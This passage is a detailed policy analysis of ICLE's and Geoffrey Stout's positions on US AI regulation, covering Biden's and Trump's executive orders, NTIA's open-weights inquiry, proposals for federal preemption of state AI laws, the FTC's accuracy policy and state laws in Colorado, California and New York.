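Stout thought the order's definitions were far too broad. The order defined AI about as broadly as NTIA had in its first inquiry, and he concluded that many programs nobody thinks of as AI might count as dual-use models. The order's text doesn't support that conclusion. A spam filter may well be "AI" under the general definition, but it does not have tens of billions of parameters, work across a wide range of contexts, or excel at dangerous tasks, and nobody trains one with 10²⁶ operations. Stout's post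 mentions neither the parameter count nor the computing threshold. His March 2024 filing to NTIA quoted the parameter count but still said that any "sufficiently sophisticated statistical-analysis tool could qualify".

His complaint about the clause on evading human control is better, because "deception or obfuscation" is vague and an official might apply it to almost any capable chatbot. The danger test also covered models that "could be easily modified" to become dangerous, whatever safeguards their developers had added. These phrases left doubt about which large general-purpose models the order covered. The Commerce Department could also change the computing threshold, and even a fixed threshold would have covered more developers as computing became cheaper.

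Stout's second concern was open-source work, in which developers publish their code or models for others to use. He expected companies with little revenue to keep quiet about early projects, or give them up, to avoid the cost of reporting. He asked why a developer in a garage would pursue open-source work if the order covered tools such as TensorFlow and PyTorch. But these are code libraries for building models, not trained models, and using them for a small project did not trigger the reporting duty. The order also did not prohibit publishing model weights. Stout's concern makes more sense for a university consortium or start-up that wanted to train a very large model in the open and had no legal department.

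Stout notes that the order specified no penalties, so they would have to come from the statutes behind it. The Defense Production Act allows fines of up to $10,000 and a year in prison. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act allows civil fines of up to $365,579, or criminal fines of up to $1 million and 20 years in prison. Stout lists both statutes without explaining that they applied to different rules. Biden invoked the emergency-powers statute for rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models and to have their foreign resellers verify customers' identities. A developer that failed to report on its own model faced the smaller penalties of the Defense Production Act.

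*The Biden Executive Order on AI* (Abbott, 2023), published on the same blog on 3 November, objected mainly to the order's passages on competition, workers and civil rights. The order encouraged the Federal Trade Commission to consider making competition rules for AI, a power that Abbott argued it almost certainly lacked. He did not object to the security provisions, saying that they might be well founded and that he was not qualified to judge them. He wanted the administration to keep the parts that dealt with core federal concerns, so his post does not support Stout's attack on the reporting rules.

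### Open weights and marginal risk

Biden's order also required a public consultation on models whose weights anyone can download, which became NTIA's second inquiry. In his March 2024 filing, Stout told NTIA that it was asking the wrong question by trying to define "open". He argued that neither open nor closed development is inherently more harmful. Open models let outsiders find faults and build new products, while a closed system may be easier to secure and to use. Most consumers, for example, prefer Windows or macOS to the open-source Linux, which many programmers like. Stout concluded that regulators should leave the choice to firms and their customers.

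This is a reasonable account of competition between business models, but it barely covers misuse. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) describes how people can remove a published model's safeguards by training it further and then pass on the altered copy. The original developer cannot see what they do with it or withdraw their access. Users sometimes get around the safeguards on closed models too, but the developer can still monitor their use and cut them off.

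The filing is less hostile to government oversight than the blog post. Stout would accept impact assessments, ethical reviews and continued monitoring for high-risk uses such as policing and the military. He also suggested public databases of AI incidents and standardised reporting of how AI systems perform, so that regulators could learn as the technology developed. Regulators would probably learn little about the most advanced models without something like the reports he had criticised in November, unless companies volunteered the information.

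NTIA received 332 comments and published its conclusions in July 2024. It found too little evidence to decide either that restrictions on open weights were warranted or that they never would be. It recommended that the government collect evidence, including through compulsory audits and disclosures where appropriate, and track how long open models take to match the capabilities of leading closed ones. NTIA also wanted to keep the option of restricting some future models if the risks outweigh the benefits.

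ICLE approved of how NTIA reached this result. In its September 2024 comments to NIST, ICLE called NTIA's marginal-risk test "eminently sensible", and Stout praised its "empirical grounding" in March 2025. The test guards against blaming open models for information that anyone can find in a library. But NTIA devised it to compare open models with the alternatives, and it can mislead when used to decide whether powerful models in general need rules. Suppose a closed model creates 10 units of risk and an open one creates 12. If later models create 100 and 102, the marginal risk of openness is still 2, although both kinds have become far more dangerous.

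NTIA also acknowledged that the evidence needed to justify a restriction might appear only after someone had built or released a dangerous model. This is a serious problem for open weights, because by then it is too late to restrict that model. NTIA's answer was to build up the government's capacity to monitor and test models in advance. The test is of little use without that programme, although ICLE's praise for the test does not amount to support for the programme.

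### From compulsory reports to voluntary review

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. He told Congress in a letter, printed in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), that he had used Executive Order 14148, which revoked 78 orders and memoranda at once. Stout's March 2025 filing mistakenly attributes the revocation to Executive Order 14179, which Trump signed three days later. Order 14179, reproduced in the Benton Institute's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, refers to Biden's order as already revoked and directs officials to review what agencies had done under it. The error does not affect Stout's argument.

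*Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the Trump administration abruptly postponed signing an order on advanced AI models in late May 2026, then released a nearly identical one on 2 June. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, identifies two notable changes. The May draft gave the government up to 90 days with a new model, which some people in the industry had wanted to cut to 14, and the signed order gave it up to 30. The signed order also added the commerce secretary to the officials the responsible agencies must consult.

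Under *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be at cyber operations to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers may ask whether their model qualifies, give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners. A clause provides that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

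| | October 2023 order | June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Published: 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for biological data | Classified tests of cyber capability |
| What developers provide | Reports on training, security and test results | Access to the model itself |
| Participation | Compulsory | Voluntary |

Stout welcomed the order the same day in an ICLE press statement, *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026). He praised it for treating AI as a matter of national security without requiring a "federal permission slip" for every model. But he warned that a review based on classified tests and final federal decisions could "grow teeth later" and become de facto gatekeeping. He said a future administration might use it to pressure developers over lawful content or draw them into unlawful surveillance. He compared it with the Clipper Chip,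 a 1990s government plan for encryption hardware that officials could unlock, and with that decade's export controls on encryption.

This is a better argument than the one he made about definitions in 2023. A developer could check whether Biden's computing threshold applied to a model, but cannot do the same with a classified test. Stout was less persuasive when he questioned the need for the reviews. He said that new models seem to improve at finding software vulnerabilities gradually rather than in jumps, so a single release may add little risk. Even if that is right, ten successive improvements of 10 per cent make a model about 2.6 times as capable, and one of them may be enough to make the risk significant.

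Federal gatekeeping began sooner than Stout's warning implied. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, the rules on sending sensitive technology abroad, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published in October 2026 by Lawfare, which covers law and national security, describes the result as a licensing system in practice. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework.

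These events partly bear out Stout's warning, but the compulsion came from a different source, export controls. The order's clause against licensing limits only what that section authorises, and another clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers. The Commerce Department could therefore use export controls against Anthropic while the review stayed voluntary on paper. This complicates ICLE's general preference for existing law over new AI statutes, because a licensing statute could at least set public criteria, a deadline for decisions and a right of appeal. Anthropic, which lost its products for nearly three weeks, was also one of the largest developers, whereas ICLE expects regulation to hurt small entrants most.

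### A power to block training

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for more federal power but wanted Congress to define it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed that the leading developers face mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside their companies. The government could block risky training. He opposed a general pause, but proposed that developers wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

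The power to block training goes well beyond both executive orders. Biden's required developers to report what they were doing, and Trump's invites them to hand over a model shortly before release. Neither lets officials stop a model that is dangerous even before release, for example because someone could steal it or because its developer is already using it to build a successor. But to block training, officials would have to judge the danger of a model that does not yet exist or is only partly trained, so ICLE's objections to speculative regulation apply more strongly here than to Biden's reporting rules.

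David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to serve itself, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Anthropic is a large incumbent, and ICLE's $1 million example shows how it could gain from some of Amodei's proposals. Outside tests and resident evaluators are largely flat costs, which a new competitor would find harder to bear, so the charge is plausible for the testing requirements, depending on where Congress set the threshold. It fits the waiting period much less well, because the wait would fall on whichever company had just built a much stronger model and would give its competitors two or three months to catch up. A leading company would be raising its own costs more than its rivals', which is the opposite of what Williamson's dominant firm does.

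## Existing agencies and state AI laws

ICLE mostly favors waiting over giving the federal government new powers over developers. In October 2025, Fruits and colleagues recommended "strategic forbearance". Agencies would keep enforcing technology-neutral laws, which forbid conduct such as fraud or discrimination regardless of the tool used, and would gather evidence before writing detailed rules for AI. Congress would stop the states from regulating how companies build AI models.

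### The value of waiting

A government that waits can still adopt a rule later, when it knows more. Economists call the value of keeping that choice open "option value".

Suppose a rule would cost $30 billion, and officials think there is a 40 per cent chance that the danger it prevents is real. Acting now costs the full $30 billion. If they wait a year and learn whether the danger is real, they spend the money only if it is, so waiting costs 0.4 × $30 billion = $12 billion on average.

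This assumes that no serious harm occurs during the year. If a real danger does irreversible damage of L before the rule takes effect, waiting costs 12 + 0.4L on average. That exceeds the rule's cost of 30 when L is above 45, so a loss just over one and a half times the cost of the rule is enough to make acting now the better choice.

Fruits and colleagues treat premature regulation as the irreversible step, citing a 1974 article by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher. But Arrow and Fisher were writing about environmental preservation, where the irreversible step is development, such as felling an ancient forest, and they favoured holding back on it. Publishing the weights of a dangerous model is irreversible in much the same way, whereas a legislature can repeal a rule.

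ICLE wants every new AI rule to expire on a set date or undergo periodic review, which would make repeal easier. The more effective these provisions are, the weaker the argument for waiting becomes. If repealing an unnecessary rule recovers half its cost, acting now costs 21 on average (0.4 × 30 plus 0.6 × 15), which is less than the average cost of waiting once L exceeds 22.5.

Waiting also makes sense only if officials learn from it. Fruits and colleagues suggest waivers and pilot programmes, which would produce useful data on driverless cars or diagnostic software. But they propose no new duty for developers to report on advanced models still in the laboratory, so the government might learn very little about those.

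### The spaceflight precedent

ICLE's model for forbearance is the Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act of 2004, which delayed federal safety rules for commercial human spaceflight unless a serious incident occurred. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) could still license launches, investigate accidents and enforce safety standards protecting the general public. Operators had to warn passengers of the risks in writing, disclose their vehicles' safety records and obtain informed consent, and they remained liable in tort.

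Fruits and colleagues are right that this was more than doing nothing. But it is an odd precedent for an organisation that opposes licensing AI developers. Congress delayed rules to protect people who chose to board a spacecraft, and kept a licensing system to protect everyone else. A close equivalent for AI would let informed users take their own risks but require a licence for any model that could seriously harm other people.

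The evidence that forbearance succeeded is also loose. ICLE credits it with enabling reusable rockets, private space stations and lunar landers, and cites a global space economy of $613 billion in 2024. Much of that economy is satellites and satellite services, which don't carry passengers, so a delay in passenger-safety rules cannot explain their growth.

ICLE gives 2023 as the end of the delay. The 2004 Act set it to end in 2012, but Congress has extended it several times, including in 2024, when it moved the end date to 2028. An industry that benefits from a temporary delay has a strong incentive to ask for an extension.

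### Who enforces the existing law

Fruits and colleagues offer three main cases as evidence that existing law applies to AI, including those of DoNotPay and iTutorGroup. In early 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, finalised an order against DoNotPay, a company that advertised a "robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that DoNotPay employed no lawyers and had not tested whether its AI could provide legal help. In 2023 iTutorGroup agreed to pay $365,000 to settle allegations by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) that it had programmed its recruiting software to reject older applicants.

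In the SafeRent case, tenants challenged a screening system that used credit history and debts unrelated to renting. They argued that these factors disproportionately hurt Black and Hispanic renters. The Justice Department only filed a statement supporting the tenants in their private lawsuit, but ICLE presents the case as an example of the department acting against algorithmic discrimination.

These cases show that a company cannot escape the law on deception or discrimination by using an algorithm. ICLE goes further and says there is "no gap in legal authority" requiring new AI-specific discrimination laws. Even if ICLE is right, victims still need someone willing to use that authority.

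The FTC still brings deception cases, and in July 2026 it cited recent actions over misleading claims about AI products, according to Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026). Federal enforcement against discrimination has changed much more. The EEOC removed its 2023 guidance on hiring algorithms from its website, so ICLE cites an archived copy. In Executive Order 14281 of April 2025, President Trump told agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability, which covers practices that disadvantage a protected group without adequate justification, even unintentionally.

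The tenants in SafeRent relied on disparate impact, but the EEOC's case against iTutorGroup did not, because the company had allegedly programmed its software to reject people by age. Federal agencies could therefore bring another case like iTutorGroup under current policy, but they would be unlikely to support tenants in another case like SafeRent. Private plaintiffs and state officials can still sue. The change matters for AI because a model can learn a biased pattern from old data without anyone programming it to discriminate.

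It also undercuts part of ICLE's plan, which relies on the EEOC to police discrimination once Congress has displaced some state laws. Fruits and colleagues want the agency to say which statistical tests employers may use to check for adverse impact. The guidance the EEOC had removed covered how to assess adverse impact.

### Rules written for human operators

Fruits and colleagues want to change existing law where it assumes a human operator or a product that never changes. Federal aviation rules require pilots to hold a medical certificate, which makes no sense for an autonomous aircraft. Car standards require a foot-operated brake. Manufacturers can ask for an exemption, as General Motors did in January 2018. Regulators took 15 months to seek public comment and had made no final decision when the company withdrew its petition in 2020.

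The Food and Drug Administration designed its medical-device approval process for fixed products such as pacemakers, which creates a similar problem for software that keeps learning. The agency already lets manufacturers describe planned changes in advance. ICLE also wants provisional approval for promising AI devices, based on limited clinical data and followed by mandatory monitoring.

ICLE would replace equipment requirements for cars with performance tests. A manufacturer would have to show that its vehicle can stay in its lane, avoid obstacles and respond to traffic signals. This is sensible, and it also regulates cars before harm occurs. Regulators can write such a test because they know roughly what a car should do, but they would find it much harder to write one for a general-purpose model.

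### What Congress would take from the states

Fruits and colleagues want Congress to preempt (override) state laws on the design, development, training and validation of AI models. Preemption would cover rules about training data, developers' techniques and the tests they run during development. States could still enforce general laws against fraud, deception, discrimination and unsafe products.

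This leaves out an important group of laws that Colorado, California and New York City have adopted specifically to regulate the use of AI in decisions about people, such as whom to hire. These are not general laws, but they mostly regulate businesses that use AI, and ICLE distinguishes developing a model from using one. ICLE's main example of costly fragmentation is a company that sells hiring software in those three places. Its proposal might leave most of that company's problem unsolved unless Congress counted a bias audit as "validation".

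ICLE's template is the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which bars states from enforcing laws "related to a price, route, or service of an air carrier". Fruits and colleagues want "similarly broad" wording for AI. In *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992), the Supreme Court held that the airline statute stopped states from using their general consumer-protection laws against misleading fare advertisements. ICLE wants states to keep such laws, so Congress would need to protect them explicitly. Otherwise, courts could easily find that a fraud claim about a model's abilities is "related to" its design.

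ICLE wants Congress to act because it does not think developers can rely on the Constitution to protect them from state AI laws. Under the dormant Commerce Clause doctrine, courts can strike down a state law if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. But in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld California's restrictions on selling pork from closely confined pigs. Fruits and colleagues read the decision to mean that a company has little ground for complaint if it can choose to leave the state's market. Pork producers could run separate operations for California, but AI developers cannot realistically train a different model for each state, and the publisher of an open model cannot control where people use it. ICLE therefore thinks courts should find the burden on AI developers excessive.

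The argument is strong when applied to a state rule that dictates how a developer trains a model, but much weaker when applied to ICLE's own example, California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish documentation about their training data. A developer can comply by publishing one document for the whole country, without training a separate model.

To show the cost of inconsistent state laws, Fruits and colleagues cite an estimate of more than $1 trillion, including at least $200 billion for small businesses. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation made that estimate in 2022 for state privacy laws over ten years, so it averages about $100 billion a year and does not measure the cost of AI laws. ICLE also says that costs multiply as more states regulate, and that the strictest state tends to set a national standard. Both can happen, but firms that follow the strictest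 rule everywhere need only one compliance system, so their costs do not multiply.

### The fight over preemption

Congress rejected two attempts to preempt state AI laws in 2025. National Law Review's *State AG's Oppose FCC's Efforts to Preempt State Laws Regulating AI* (2025) describes a failed proposal in May for a ten-year ban on such laws, and a later one that Congress left out of the annual defence bill after 36 state attorneys general objected. Stout had defended the ten-year moratorium in May as a "strategic pause".

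In September 2025, between those two attempts, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecommunications, opened an inquiry into preempting state AI laws itself. In December, 23 attorneys general replied that it lacked this power and that preemption would harm the states. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, argued that state officials are often the first to receive consumers' complaints and can respond quickly to new threats. EPIC (2026) and two other advocacy groups also denied that Congress had given the FCC this power. They called preemption unwise and unpopular, pointing to how actively the states were legislating.

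TechFreedom, a think tank that supports preemption, agrees with these opponents about the FCC. In *Comments of TechFreedom*, Dunstan, Szóka and Jung (2025) argue that only Congress can displace the state laws they oppose. They say that sending data over communications networks no more puts AI under the FCC than carrying crops on highways puts farming under the Department of Transportation.

ICLE's argument for gathering evidence could also support state regulation. If nobody knows which rules work, letting states try different ones is a good way to find out. The best objection is that one state's rule on training can change the model everyone uses, leaving no unaffected states for comparison. That objection barely applies to a rule about how Colorado employers use hiring software, because employers in Utah don't have to change what they do.

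On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which told the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state AI laws and make states that have them ineligible for certain federal funds. The order puts pressure on states but does not preempt their laws, because an executive order cannot repeal a state law. In ICLE's press statement *Executive Order to Establish Unified National AI Standard Secures U.S. Competitiveness* (2025), Stout welcomed the order and called fifty different sets of core technical rules "an act of self-sabotage". He added that states' traditional responsibilities, including privacy, should remain "fully intact", although ICLE's $1 trillion figure is an estimate of what inconsistent state privacy laws cost.

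Stout also welcomed the White House's national framework in March 2026. In ICLE's statement, he said it struck "a defensible balance" on preemption, though legislation and litigation would have to settle the limits of state authority. He warned that political pressure in Congress could undermine the framework's restraint.

### The FTC and accurate chatbots

The December order also directed the FTC to explain when its ban on deceptive practices preempts state laws that require changes to truthful AI outputs. The agency proposed a policy statement in July 2026. As Arnold & Porter explain, the FTC assumes that AI companies have led customers to expect accurate answers, so a company that secretly steers its system towards an ideological goal may be deceiving them. The FTC's main example of a state law that might encourage such steering is Colorado's, under which a developer might alter its model's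 outputs to avoid liability for discrimination.

ICLE objected to much of the FTC's proposal, even though it offered a federal argument against state AI laws. In its comments to the FTC, ICLE argues that choosing training material and setting policies for a chatbot's answers are editorial judgments that the First Amendment protects. Even false statements generally receive that protection unless they fall into a category such as fraud or defamation. The FTC may punish false advertising but may not decide which answers are balanced or true. *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* (Noble and Tsukayama, 2026), published by the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, likewise objects to the government making itself the "arbiter of truth".

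ICLE also rejects most of the FTC's preemption theory. It says it knows of no state AI law that makes it impossible to also comply with the FTC Act, and notes that courts have long let state consumer-protection laws operate alongside that Act. The legal analysis is careful and goes against ICLE's own policy preference.

ICLE's reading of the FTC's powers also narrows the existing law that it relies on elsewhere. ICLE points out that the major AI companies warn users about errors, and it doubts that broad claims of accuracy would mislead a reasonable customer who had seen those warnings. It also expects the FTC to lose if it treats inaccurate answers as an unfair practice. DoNotPay would still have been in trouble because it made specific claims about its product. But a chatbot company that promised little and posted clear warnings would have much less to fear from the FTC, even if its answers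 misled many people. On ICLE's reading, the FTC would have little power to help those people, though some might be able to sue under other laws.

### State laws in late 2026

Congress had not passed a general preemption law by early December 2026, but several proposals resembled ICLE's. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft bill, described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, and would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks.

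In July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would set national standards for independent audits and incident reports (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports on a Senate draft that went further. It would override state AI laws, but also give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models. ICLE wants preemption without such new federal mandates, but the members of Congress writing these bills are offering the two together.

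Colorado, the administration's main target, had meanwhile repealed its 2024 AI Act, which never took effect, and replaced it on 14 May 2026, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). Under the new law, a business must tell people when AI materially influences an important decision about them, such as one about a job or loan. If the decision goes against them, the business must explain the AI's role and tell them how to correct inaccurate personal data on request.

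Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, compares Colorado's law with California's new rules on automated decisions, both of which take effect on 1 January 2027. California's rules generally exempt smaller businesses and apply only where AI substantially replaces human judgment, whereas Colorado's law has no size exemption and also covers AI that assists a person. California usually requires a business to offer an opt-out or a human appeal. These differences are better evidence of a patchwork than ICLE's privacy figure, though they don't show what a patchwork costs.

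Colorado was still finishing its detailed rules in October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least a year to comply and complained that the state had not estimated the cost. The attorney general's office had promised only to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations".

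The compliance site AI Law Tracker lists New York's RAISE Act, which covers the safety of the most advanced models, as also taking effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's law on AI in employment has been in force since January 2026. Since October, Connecticut employers have had to disclose in formal layoff notices whether AI was involved, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026).

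| State law | What it mainly regulates | Effective | Likely result under ICLE's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York RAISE Act | Safety of the most advanced models | January 2027 | Mostly falls |
| California AB 2013 | Disclosure of training data | January 2026 | Falls |
| California automated-decision rules | Businesses' use of AI | January 2027 | Probably stands |
| Colorado's replacement law | Use of AI in important decisions | January 2027 | Mostly stands |
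| Illinois employment law | Employers' use of AI | January 2026 | Probably stands |
| Connecticut layoff notices | Employers' disclosures | October 2026 | Probably stands |
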